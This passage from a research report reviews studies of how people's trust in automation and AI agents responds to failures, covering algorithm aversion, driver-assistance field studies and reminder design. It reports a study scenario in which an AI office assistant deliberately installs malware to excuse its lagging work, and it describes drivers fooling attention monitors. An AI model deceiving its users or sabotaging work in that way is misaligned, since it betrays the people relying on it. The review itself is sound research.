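These experiments were about advice, and an agent's actions often leave clearer evidence of a mistake than advice does. Geoffrey Fowler found out about his US$31 eggs because he had to pay for them. But if an agent compares flights and leaves out the cheapest one, its user may never know. Early failures can make people more vigilant only if they notice the failures. If agents stop making obvious mistakes before they stop making subtle ones, their users may relax too early.

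### Aids that are worse than none

Wickens and Dixon estimated in 2007 that automated diagnostic aids stop being worthwhile when their reliability falls below about 70 to 75%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* that people with an aid below this range may make more errors and work less efficiently than people with no aid.

In Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, students sorted shapes into two categories, sometimes alone and sometimes with suggestions from an aid. They answered more slowly with an aid that was right half the time than alone, perhaps because its suggestions distracted them. An aid that was right 82% of the time didn't make them significantly faster or slower.

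*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) points to evidence that people depend on automation less as its reliability falls, but may keep depending on it when reliability is below about 75%, even if they would perform better without it. Zhang and colleagues say one reason is that people use flawed automation to save mental effort for other tasks.

The 70 to 75% threshold doesn't transfer directly to agents, because an agent does the work itself and the user may only have to check the result. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand and checking the agent's attempt takes 5 minutes. If the user catches every failure and redoes the task, and failures do no other damage, the agent saves time on average if it succeeds more than one time in six. If checking takes 20 minutes, it has to succeed more than two times in three. A user who keeps using an agent that fails a third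 of the time may therefore be choosing sensibly, especially if its work is easy to check. If the agent can also delete files or spend money, its reliability may have to be much higher than in these examples.

### Early failures and late ones

If people's first experiences with agents shape how they treat later ones, the timing of failures should matter. Researchers know of a *first-failure effect*, in which people respond worst to the first failure of a system that has worked well until then. The students in Bahner and colleagues' study who had only heard a warning are a clear example. However, this effect depends on whether a person has seen a failure before, and a first failure can come early or late.

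Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (*How Can I Trust You?*, 2025) varied when the automation failed in a driving simulator. Forty people with little or no experience of automated driving used a system that steered and kept to a set speed. They could watch YouTube videos but remained responsible for safety. On their third drive, which lasted about 15 minutes, the car twice swerved strongly towards the next lane for about 20 seconds. This happened near the beginning for half of the drivers and towards the end for the other half. Drivers rated their trust from 1 to 7 eight times during the drive, and eye-tracking glasses recorded where they were looking.

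Trust fell immediately, by 31% on average after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers analysed recovery in the early-failure group, where trust had begun to rise by ten seconds after the second swerve ended and eventually recovered fully. These drivers also watched the road more after the failure, but by the end of the drive they watched it about as much as at the start.

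The finding that timing made no difference is uncertain. Each group had 20 drivers, and individuals differed widely, so the results are compatible with late failures reducing trust by anywhere from about 12 percentage points less than early ones to about 19 points more. The "early" failure also wasn't early in the drivers' experience of automation, since they had already completed two drives, and on the second the car had swerved slightly four times in heavy rain. Ebinger and colleagues told the drivers that each drive used a different version of the system, but the drivers may still have carried over what they had learned.

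The second drive also showed that people respond to danger they can see. Average trust fell from 5.7 in the first drive, which took place in sunshine, to 3.8 in the second. Drivers took manual control more than twice as often, and the share of time they spent looking at the videos dropped from 42% to 27%. The researchers had told them that half of their pay depended on how well they drove.

Earlier studies of the timing of failures had contradicted each other. Desai and colleagues, who studied people working with robots, found in one experiment that late failures damaged trust more and in another that early failures did. Ebinger and colleagues attribute this to how trust was measured. The first experiment used a questionnaire at the end, when a late failure was still fresh. The second added up changes in trust over the whole session, which ended before people could fully regain trust after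 a late failure.

The same reaction can support both conclusions. Suppose that a failure always lowers trust from 6 to 4, and that trust then rises by half a point at each rating until it is back at 6.

| Timing of the failure | Eight trust ratings in order | Average | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first rating | 6, 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6, 6, 6 | 5.4 | 6 |
| After the sixth rating | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 4, 4.5 | 5.6 | 4.5 |

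Although people reacted to both failures in exactly the same way, the early one looks worse when the ratings are averaged and the late one looks worse in the final rating. Surveys that ask about trust in agents only once have the same problem.

People's first experiences mattered much more in another experiment. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, asked 80 online workers to judge whether images contained more orange or more blue. An automated assistant recommended an answer each time, and participants learned the correct answer after every trial. Over 300 trials, the assistant's reliability rose in steps from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

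The group that started with a perfect assistant trusted it more throughout, and trust in both groups stayed about the same as reliability changed. By the end, this group trusted an assistant that was no better than chance more than the other group trusted a perfect one. Their accuracy also followed the assistant's reliability more closely, which suggests that they relied on it more. Feedback was available after every answer, so hidden failures can't explain the result.

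Zhang and colleagues, however, describe a simulated X-ray screening experiment in which people did change their estimates of an aid's reliability as its performance changed, especially if they had high expectations of automation. Mistakes in the colour task were much easier to ignore than a car swerving towards another lane, because the images were nearly half orange and half blue and a mistake had little consequence. This may have encouraged people to stick with their first impression.

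Ebinger and colleagues' drivers experienced brief failures in a system that otherwise worked, whereas Holland and Neyedli's participants saw an assistant gradually get better or worse. The second case is closer to that of someone who starts with a poor agent and uses better ones over several years. If the colour experiment is a good guide, this person will be slow to notice the improvement and will continue to trust agents less than someone who started later. Early failures would then cause lasting distrust, which would contradict the simple trust model, in which a user who stays with an improving agent soon trusts it about as much as anyone else does.

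The experiments also differ in how long people stayed vigilant. Students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment kept checking diagnoses for up to two hours after one failure, while drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' experiment went back to their videos within minutes. The drivers could see that the car had stopped swerving, whereas the students could tell that a diagnosis was correct only by checking it. If this explains the difference, an agent's failures will keep users vigilant mainly when they can't easily tell that the problem is over.

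### Hours in a laboratory and months of use

Manzey and colleagues point out that the effects they studied normally develop over months or years, while a laboratory has to reproduce them in a couple of hours. People who are still cautious after 20 correct diagnoses might not be after 2,000. Drivers' growing inattention on real roads suggests that caution may well wear off over longer periods. Even within a single session, people who review agents' commands catch fewer of the dangerous ones as time goes on.

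Participants in these experiments were also expected to check the automation. Manzey and colleagues paid each student €70, trained them to find faults by hand and told them to verify the aid's diagnoses. Someone using an agent to plan a holiday has no such instructions and may not know how to check its work. The experiments therefore probably overestimate how much ordinary users check, both before and after a failure.

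Participants couldn't abandon the product either. The drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' study could take the wheel whenever they wanted, but they couldn't sell the car. This has the advantage of ruling out survivor selection, but it also means these experiments can't measure how many people would have stopped using the system after it failed, which is the most obvious form of rejection.

The experimenters measured trust, attention and errors, but not what standard people held the system or its maker to. A student who opened nearly every reading after a failure may have found an occasional wrong diagnosis acceptable, or may have thought that nobody should have put such an aid on a spacecraft.

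## Experiments on how people react to AI errors

Unlike in the monitoring experiments, people in some studies could choose a human instead of the machine, or were asked what a tool was worth to them after they had seen it fail. These studies measure rejection more directly, and most found some rejection.

### Giving up on an algorithm

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students used an automated aid to help them judge whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. One would expect this of people who assume that automation works perfectly.

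In the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants and a statistical model made predictions from the same data. In three studies, they used application data to predict how well real business school students had done. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their cash bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one study it was a stranger.

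In four of the studies, people saw the past results of the model's forecasts, the human's, both or neither before choosing which to bet on. In all four, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even though human forecasts had 15–29% more error in the business school task and 90–97% more in the airline task. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better. In three of the four studies, even those who saw the model do better were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its results. Seeing the human's larger errors did little to reduce people's confidence in the human.

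People had also expected far too much. In the largest study, which had 1,036 participants, those who had seen no forecasts thought the model would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. People who had seen it make mistakes still expected about 15, more than twice the actual number. Much of their loss of confidence therefore corrected an overestimate, though only partly. If the first users of AI agents had similarly high expectations, some disappointment was unavoidable.

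Inflated expectations don't explain everything, though. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to get an answer exactly right, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

### Reasons to keep an imperfect algorithm

Later research showed that people don't dislike algorithms in general. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reviews research finding that this happens with quantitative estimates, for example, and that people are often indifferent between the two when they don't know how well either performs. These findings are compatible with algorithm aversion, which appears mainly after people have seen an algorithm err.

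Two later findings suggest that people might react less harshly to AI agents than to the statistical model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Many agents let users correct a draft or change an order before it goes out, which might keep people using them after an error. Berger and colleagues found that bad advice reduces reliance on an algorithm more than on a human, unless the algorithm can learn. Participants in the 2015 study thought that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes. People using an agent that its maker updates every few months may instead expect the next version to fix a mistake.

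The 2015 experiments also left out the main attraction of an agent, which is that it saves work. In the business school study, participants had to make all ten of their own forecasts even if they had chosen to bet on the model, so relying on themselves took no extra effort. A person who gives up on an agent after a bad booking has to go back to booking trips by hand.

### What people will pay for a tool that fails

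*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested reactions to a newer kind of AI, a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. The 577 participants were representative of US adults by age, gender and race. Each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, predicting each time whether it would succeed. The researchers had arranged for one, three or five of the attempts to fail, and afterwards showed participants a summary of the results.

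Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. After each bid, a computer drew a random price. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the participant paid that price and used the tool. The bid didn't affect the price, so the best strategy was to bid exactly what the tool seemed to be worth, since bidding less risked missing a good deal and bidding more risked overpaying.

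The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Both drops were statistically significant, so seeing more errors made people less willing to use the tool.

One way to judge whether these drops are large is to compare them with the bids of someone who cares only about average winnings and expects the tool to keep succeeding at the rate just observed. To that bidder, the tool is worth $0.50 times its chance of success.

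| Errors in ten tasks | Worth at the success rate shown | Average bid | Success rate implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 | 42% |

The tool was worth $0.20 less with five errors than with one, but the average bid was only $0.06 lower, less than a third of the drop in value.

The bids were low from the start, so this may not be tolerance. People who saw one error bid $0.18 less than the tool was worth by this calculation, and people who saw five bid $0.04 less. They seem to have given the tool little credit for succeeding as well as little blame for failing. The pattern fits a simple rule in which people start out believing the tool will succeed about 39% of the time, and give that belief a weight of 70% and the demonstration a weight of 30%. The implied success rates are 54%, 48% and 42%, as in the table. Anthis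 and colleagues did not test this rule, but if it is roughly right, people would also be slow to give an agent credit for improving.

The small drop could also have other explanations that don't involve forgiveness. In the demonstration, participants had watched the tool follow someone else's instructions, but now they had to write their own, and they may have doubted their ability to get a good diagram. The new diagrams also varied in difficulty, so the demonstration was an imperfect guide to them. And participants didn't see the results of their own attempts until the end, so they couldn't use them to adjust their bids.

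Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because failing at something simple makes a tool seem unpredictable. Average bids were $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, an exploratory analysis found a clear effect among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. After five errors on easy diagrams, they bid about $0.09 less than people who follow the subject daily or weekly. Perhaps people who follow AI have learned that it fails at odd things and are no longer surprised when it does. But they may also differ in other ways, such as liking AI more.

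A failed diagram cost a participant less than half a dollar. An agent's failure can cost much more, and people may react to it more strongly.

### Familiar failures and new ones

Some failures might be easier to get used to than others. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people each solve six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot. The robot failed during the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to pick a piece up and carried on as if it were holding it. Eighteen people saw the same type of failure three times, and the other 36 saw each type once.

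Average trust in the robot fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure. After the second, it rose among people who had seen the same failure again and dipped slightly among people who had seen a new one, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. People who had seen two different failures rated the robot as significantly less intelligent, but that difference had disappeared by the third failure. One of the groups was so small that the study could easily have missed a real effect on trust, so it offers only weak evidence that repeated failures are easier to accept than varied ones.

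Tabatabaei and colleagues think that people took different failures as a sign that the whole robot was unreliable. Diane Vaughan's account of NASA suggests the opposite, since engineers there got used to scattered problems that each seemed to have their own explanation. Timing might explain the disagreement. People can easily connect three failures in half an hour, but someone whose agent makes three different mistakes in a year may never connect them.

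Tabatabaei and colleagues also report that a failure reduced trust more when the previous one had been mild than when it had been severe. If this also applies to agents, years of trivial mistakes won't prepare people for a serious one, and may make it more of a shock.

When the robot made an obvious mistake, by misplacing a piece or failing to pick one up, people trusted it more if it apologised than if it carried on silently. A vague apology that began "Something might have gone wrong with me" worked about as well as an accurate explanation followed by a repair. Acknowledging a freeze made no significant difference, perhaps because many people thought the pause was normal processing time.

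Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite two studies in which people came to trust an imperfect system more over time. Alzahrani and colleagues found that trust in a small humanoid robot rose over several sessions even though its error rate stayed constant. Kahr and colleagues found that logistics professionals came to trust an AI planning system more, although its suggestions remained imperfect.

Of the experiments, these come closest to showing people getting used to failure. They also go beyond the simple trust model, in which failures never raise trust. The logistics professionals had learned to anticipate the system's suggestions and make small adjustments, so the same error rate probably did less damage than it had at the start. An agent that gets one hotel booking in five wrong is much easier to work with if it fails only at hotels that need a phone call, because its user can make those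 bookings by hand. That user trusts the agent more but still hasn't accepted a failure that used to be unacceptable.

### One system's failure and the reputation of others

Most people will hear about more agent failures than they experience. Public tolerance depends a great deal on whether they blame one product or all of them. Longoni and colleagues studied this in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky.

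On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.32 for the other algorithm and 4.84 for the other person. Longoni and colleagues call this *algorithmic transference*. They found similar gaps in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. People who scored well on a test of knowledge about AI showed the effect too. It seems to occur mainly because people think algorithms are much more alike than humans are.

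These comparisons show that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a human's. They don't measure how much a failure damages the reputation of algorithms overall, because every participant had read about one.

The gap disappeared when the researchers told people that different states used different contractors and that their algorithms had little in common. The rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the rating for a human. In another experiment, the gap disappeared when people were told that a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help, and the rating fell from 5.39 to 4.30. Telling people that systems differ may not work as well for agents. Many agents run on the same few underlying models, so a person who becomes wary of one after hearing about another's failure may have good reason. The result for human decision-makers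 suggests that people will be more forgiving of agents that need human approval, at least if they believe that someone is really checking.

Transference may also affect what people do. Some participants read about an algorithm's errors and considered applying for disability benefits in a state that used an algorithm. Others read about a person's errors and considered applying in a state that used a person. The first group said they would be less likely to apply. A careless company could therefore make people reluctant to use its competitors' agents, while suffering only part of the harm itself.

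Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, studied deliberate wrongdoing instead of error. In their scenario, an office assistant downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind on its work. In the first experiment, the assistant was either a chatbot or a human. The chatbot's behaviour made people think worse of chatbot assistants in general, and the human's behaviour made them think worse of human assistants in general, with no significant difference between the two effects. In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated all AIs and all humans. Ezal's behaviour lowered their opinion of AIs when Ezal was an AI, but didn't lower their opinion of humans when Ezal was a human.

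Most agent failures are ordinary mistakes, so this scenario is a poor guide to how people react to a wrong purchase. It is more relevant to cases where an agent seems to have hidden something from its user or ignored an instruction.

People can lose trust in an AI system without blaming it much. Longoni and colleagues cite research in which people reacted less negatively to a company's harmful mistake when an algorithm, rather than a person, had caused it, because they held the algorithm less responsible. Manoli and colleagues review other studies in which people blamed service robots less than the firms that deployed them. However, research on self-driving cars often finds that people blame the car more than a human driver. The same error might therefore make people stop using an agent but judge its maker less harshly, or it might make them angry at the maker because blaming software seems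 pointless.

### Warnings and explanations

AI companies commonly warn that their products can make mistakes. The camouflage experiments suggest that telling people about errors can reduce their distrust. When Dzindolet and colleagues explained to students why the aid might err, the students trusted and relied on it more, even when it didn't deserve their trust. The explanation apparently gave them a reason not to take an error as proof that the aid was useless, but it didn't help them judge how much to rely on the aid.

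Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, studied an assistant that looked for meeting requests in emails and was only 50% accurate. Preparing people for its imperfections made them significantly more willing to accept it. People also judged two versions with the same accuracy very differently, depending on whether the assistant tended to miss requests or to flag requests that weren't there. Users who are told only that an agent "can make mistakes" don't learn which kind of mistake to expect.

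A general warning may therefore do less than a specific one. Tabatabaei and colleagues warned all participants that the robot might occasionally make minor errors, and trust still fell by about a point after the first failure. It might have fallen further without the warning, but the study had no unwarned group for comparison.

Promising to do better after a failure can backfire. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot made such a promise and then failed again. People lost more trust in it than in a robot that had offered no response. This fits Zeithaml and colleagues' suggestion that customers are especially unforgiving of broken promises. A company that announces it has fixed an agent's failure is taking a risk if the same failure could happen again.

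None of these studies asked whether a warning or an apology changes what people think a product's maker owes them after an error.

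## How drivers behaved with early driver-assistance systems

Drivers are the closest precedent for how people might behave over months of using AI agents, because companies have released agents in much the same way as carmakers released driver-assistance systems. Carmakers sold these systems while the systems still made mistakes, changed the software after the sale and told buyers to keep watching the road. Car owners have used imperfect automation since Tesla began offering Autopilot on its 2014 models, whereas participants in a laboratory study spend only an hour or two with a machine.

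### What the car does and what the driver must do

Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps to a set speed and slows down for the vehicle ahead, with lane centring, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. According to *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), by the American motoring organisation AAA, the driver must supervise constantly and remains responsible for driving.

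Even recent systems need drivers to supervise them. When AAA (2025) tested five cars in heavy traffic, a notable event occurred every nine minutes on average. The most common events were other cars cutting in and poor lane centring.

Most cars with partial automation monitor the driver with a camera or sensors in the steering wheel. If the driver seems inattentive, the car shows an *attention reminder*, such as a message to hold the wheel. If the driver ignores these reminders, some cars slow down and then prevent the driver from turning the automation back on, which researchers call a *lockout*.

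### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, and MIT's AgeLab have studied how drivers' attention changes over time. They lent volunteers cars fitted with cameras for four weeks and asked them to drive the cars as they would their own.

*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020) reported that drivers became more than twice as likely to be disengaged over a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist. Disengaged drivers were handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel. After correcting errors in how they had coded the video, the researchers found that the likelihood had more than tripled, though this estimate came from only ten drivers. The corrected paper, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), also found that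 drivers using adaptive cruise control alone were about as engaged as when driving manually, or more so.

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analysed those ten drivers again as group A and added 19 others as groups B and C. Most of the 29 had never driven a car with adaptive cruise control. The researchers measured the share of highway driving time the drivers spent on distractions that need the eyes and hands. These now included eating and grooming as well as using phones and dashboard controls.

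| Group | Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Distracted driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Distracted driving manually, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it in the first two weeks, but more distracted with it in the last two. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start, so there was little room for a decline in attention.

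Several things could explain group C's behaviour. Volvo had updated the software twice by then, first to keep the automated steering active in more places and then to make the reminders more insistent. The researchers had also recruited people who drove more on highways, and emphasised the benefits of the automation when training them, whereas earlier groups had heard more about its limits. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, suggests that driving a lot on roads where the system works well may have led people to relax sooner. If so, agent users may also relax fastest when they start with the tasks that agents do best.

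The statistical evidence for a change over the month is uneven. With Pilot Assist, the odds of distraction (time spent distracted divided by time spent not distracted) were 4.4 times as high in the second half of the month as in the first for group B, and 3.3 times as high for group A. However, the 95% confidence interval for group A ran from 0.96 to 11.2, so Reagan and colleagues could not rule out that nothing had changed. The increase in group A's hands-free driving was clearer, with both hands off the wheel 0.5% of the time at first and 6.2% later, although Pilot Assist required drivers to hold it.

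Group B's drivers hardly ever let go of the wheel, but they ate, groomed themselves and handled objects while driving. The share of time they spent on these activities with Pilot Assist rose from 1.1% to 24.0%. Tracking only whether their hands were on the wheel would have missed this change.

These percentages come from very little driving. In the last two weeks, the cameras recorded a total of about an hour of usable Pilot Assist driving from group A and about 36 minutes from group B. Group B's 24.7% is about nine minutes of distraction.

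People also used the system less as the month went on. Across the three groups, Pilot Assist accounted for about 28% of the recorded highway driving in the first two weeks and 16% in the last two. Reagan and colleagues think some of the original drivers tried it cautiously and then decided not to use it. If so, average attention would have fallen even if nobody became less attentive, because the figures for weeks 3 and 4 would come mainly from people who had been relaxed all along. Survivor selection may therefore affect a study even when no participants drop out.

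Improvements in the product can't explain why groups A and B in the Volvo study became more distracted, because both software updates came between groups and each driver used the same version throughout the month. But the researchers didn't report how often Pilot Assist made mistakes for each driver. The drivers may have got used to its mistakes, or they may have relaxed because it made so few. Laboratory findings on complacency make the second explanation more likely.

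Drivers did not relax in every field study. Reagan and colleagues cite research by McDonnell and colleagues in which drivers who had used partial automation for six weeks had a higher mental workload with it than when driving manually.

### Learning the timing of the reminders

The second follow-up study examined how people respond to safeguards. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, observed 14 people, 12 of them men, during their first month with Tesla's Autopilot. None had used partial automation before. At the time, Autopilot judged whether drivers were attentive by whether they applied a slight turning force to the steering wheel. If they didn't, reminders appeared in stages:

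1. A small icon and a flashing blue light told the driver to apply force to the wheel.
2. If the driver did nothing, usually for about 15 seconds, the icon turned red and the car made a sound.
3. More sounds followed, and eventually the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles driven with Autopilot. The rate of reminders that went beyond the first stage fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers triggered reminders more often but stopped them before they became unpleasant.

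Around first-stage reminders, drivers looked away from the road more in the fourth week than in the first, and the share of time they had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher. They put a hand back on the wheel about as quickly as before, in just under three seconds, but took their hands off again about a second sooner once the reminder stopped. In 126 cases, they stopped a reminder by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

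IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that drivers can learn to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". Users of agents may similarly learn to answer permission prompts faster without reading them any more carefully. If a company counted only ignored prompts, supervision would then appear to improve.

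The reminders were also often unnecessary. In about half of the first-stage cases with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. This may have led drivers to treat reminders as a nuisance. Similarly, an agent that asks permission for every harmless step may lead its user to approve every request automatically.

Stronger penalties seem to have had some effect. Four drivers had 16 lockouts in total, 12 of them by the same person. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. Three drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds, so they either hadn't understood the lockout or didn't accept it. Mueller and colleagues take the overall decline as evidence that strong safeguards can change behaviour.

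The researchers analysed behaviour only during reminders and in the ten seconds before and after them, so they don't know how attentive drivers were over whole trips. The results are also harder to interpret because the drivers were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot, and Tesla's software went through twelve versions during the study.

### Why regular users felt safe looking away

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 604 Americans who regularly used one of three such systems. IIHS first published the results in October 2022. Among other things, the researchers asked whether people were comfortable letting the car drive itself without having to watch the road, and whether it had ever done something unexpected that forced them to step in suddenly.

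| System | Comfortable not watching the road | Had to step in suddenly | Thought texting was safe with the system on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Cruise (General Motors) | 53% | 25% | 60% |
| Autopilot (Tesla) | 42% | 48% | 32% |
| ProPILOT Assist (Nissan and Infiniti) | 12% | 23% | 14% |

Most people who were comfortable not watching the road had particular conditions in mind. Among the Super Cruise users in this group, 95% named free-flowing traffic on highways with on- and off-ramps, and only 10% named heavy stop-and-go traffic. They were still mistaken, because none of these systems can replace the driver anywhere.

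The published percentages don't show that drivers who had seen their cars fail stopped caring, because they don't include how many people gave both answers. The 48% of Autopilot users who had needed to step in and the 42% who were comfortable looking away could be entirely different people. Those who had experienced a failure might even have been more cautious.

Comparing the three systems gives little support to the idea that failures made people comfortable. Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist users were about equally likely to have had to step in, yet Super Cruise users were more than four times as likely to be comfortable looking away. Autopilot users reported the most sudden interventions but ranked second in comfort. This is a crude test because it covers only three systems and doesn't account for how often each person had to step in.

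Misunderstanding explains more of drivers' behavior than tolerance does. Among Super Cruise users, 60% thought that texting was safe with the system on, compared with 2% with it off. People who believe that the car can handle the road while they text aren't accepting its failures, because they don't expect it to fail. They would need a more accurate idea of what the system can do rather than a higher standard for it.

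Design and marketing probably contributed to the misunderstanding. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes television commercials for it in which drivers clapped along to a song. It also points out that the name "Autopilot" suggests a more capable system than "ProPILOT Assist" does. Calling a product an "agent" may also lead people to expect more independence than it can safely have.

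The three systems also attracted different buyers. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35, and both groups were mostly men, while ProPILOT Assist owners were more evenly divided by sex and age. The survey can't separate the effects of these differences from the effects of each system's design. It also excluded 256 people who said they never or almost never used the automation in their cars. Some of them may have stopped using it after a failure, so the survey provides little evidence about drivers who rejected the automation.

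IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), a survey of 1,260 regular users, provides better evidence on design. Some systems allow shared steering, which means they keep centring the car in its lane when the driver steers a little, while others stop. Participants watched a video, filmed from the driver's seat, in which their car passed a pickup truck that was towing a trailer and weaving in and out of its lane. Owners of cars with shared steering were 48% less likely than other owners to say they would leave the wheel alone. Most participants thought their car allowed shared steering whether or not it did, so beliefs about the design can't easily explain the difference.

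IIHS suggests that repeatedly having to turn a system back on makes people reluctant to step in. An agent that abandons a whole task when its user corrects one step could discourage corrections in the same way. However, the participants had bought different cars and were describing what they would do, so their answers don't prove that the design caused the difference.

### Drivers who look away still want safeguards

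Many drivers supervised their cars poorly, but they didn't seem to want carmakers to allow it. In Mueller and colleagues' survey of regular users, 56–57% of each group called attention reminders extremely helpful for getting drivers to pay attention, and about half felt extremely safe knowing their system had them. Fewer (43–45%) called lockouts extremely helpful, and among people who said they had experienced one, the share was 39% for Super Cruise users and 32% for Autopilot users.

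*Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (IIHS, 2022) describes a national survey of more than 1,000 drivers. More of them preferred partial automation that requires hands on the wheel than preferred hands-free systems, and most were comfortable with the car monitoring them, even with a camera aimed at their face. But some who preferred hands-free systems said they wanted more opportunity to do other things while driving.

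People can therefore supervise a system less while still thinking that its maker should build in protections. Some respondents who praised reminders may have been thinking of other drivers. A few who had received reminders admitted to fooling the monitoring system, for example by strapping a water bottle to the steering wheel. Agent users might similarly support mandatory permission prompts but turn off their own. These surveys asked about safeguards, but not about what a carmaker owes its customers when the automation makes a mistake.

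### Newer systems and stricter monitoring

Carmakers have since used cameras more often to check where drivers are looking. Super Cruise already had such a camera at the time of the 2021 survey, but its users were the most likely to say they looked away from the road for more than a few seconds. A camera's effect presumably depends on how long the system lets drivers look away and how it then responds.

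*Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025) followed 27 drivers for 14 months, during which they drove 354,768 miles with a new system engaged. The system monitored the drivers and gave increasingly strong alerts, and the drivers were highly responsive to them. The study covers far more driving than the earlier ones and suggests that people don't simply learn to ignore alerts. But a quick response doesn't show that the driver was watching the road beforehand. The Autopilot newcomers also responded quickly, even as they became less attentive.

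*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) reports a more direct test of how failures affect attention. In one of its experiments, people repeated a drive five times, and only some of them encountered situations that the automation couldn't handle. Both groups looked away from the road about 20% of the time, with no significant change over the drives. Those who had encountered the system's limits looked at the instrument display more, perhaps to check what the automation was doing.

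In this experiment, failures did not make people complacent or noticeably more watchful of the road. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that exposure to failures makes drivers relax, though five drives is a short time to develop a habit.

### Where cars and agents differ

Drivers can be hurt in a crash, which gives them a strong reason to supervise, yet many still looked away. An agent's users are often elsewhere, so they might supervise even less. But less supervision is weaker evidence of complacency with agents, because leaving an agent alone with a harmless task is often sensible, whereas looking away from the road for long is never sensible with these driving systems.

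Drivers also usually notice when something goes wrong. They can see the car drift towards the next lane, or may soon feel it if they aren't watching. An AI agent's failures can stay hidden from its user, who then has little chance to become tolerant of them or angry about them.

Cars are harder to supervise than AI agents in one respect, because drivers have less time to react. At 62 miles per hour, the average speed in the Volvo study, a car travels about 28 metres every second, and it can't pause while the driver finishes reading a message. An agent usually can, so its maker could require the user's approval before every payment or deletion, and a user who was away for an hour would lose only time. Supervising agents could therefore work better than supervising cars, provided that users read what they approve.

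Drivers can endanger other people too, but they usually share the danger. The user of an agent may get all the benefit of not checking it while someone else bears the loss, like the stranger whom an agent removed from a waiting list. The user may then have nothing to tolerate, and the stranger can't supervise the agent or stop using it.

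## How the public, courts and regulators reacted to driving-automation crashes

People who never buy automated cars still share the road with them. They can refuse to ride in driverless taxis, sit on juries after crashes or vote for stricter rules. Their reactions over the past decade show how the public, and not only buyers, responded to an early technology that sometimes failed in public.

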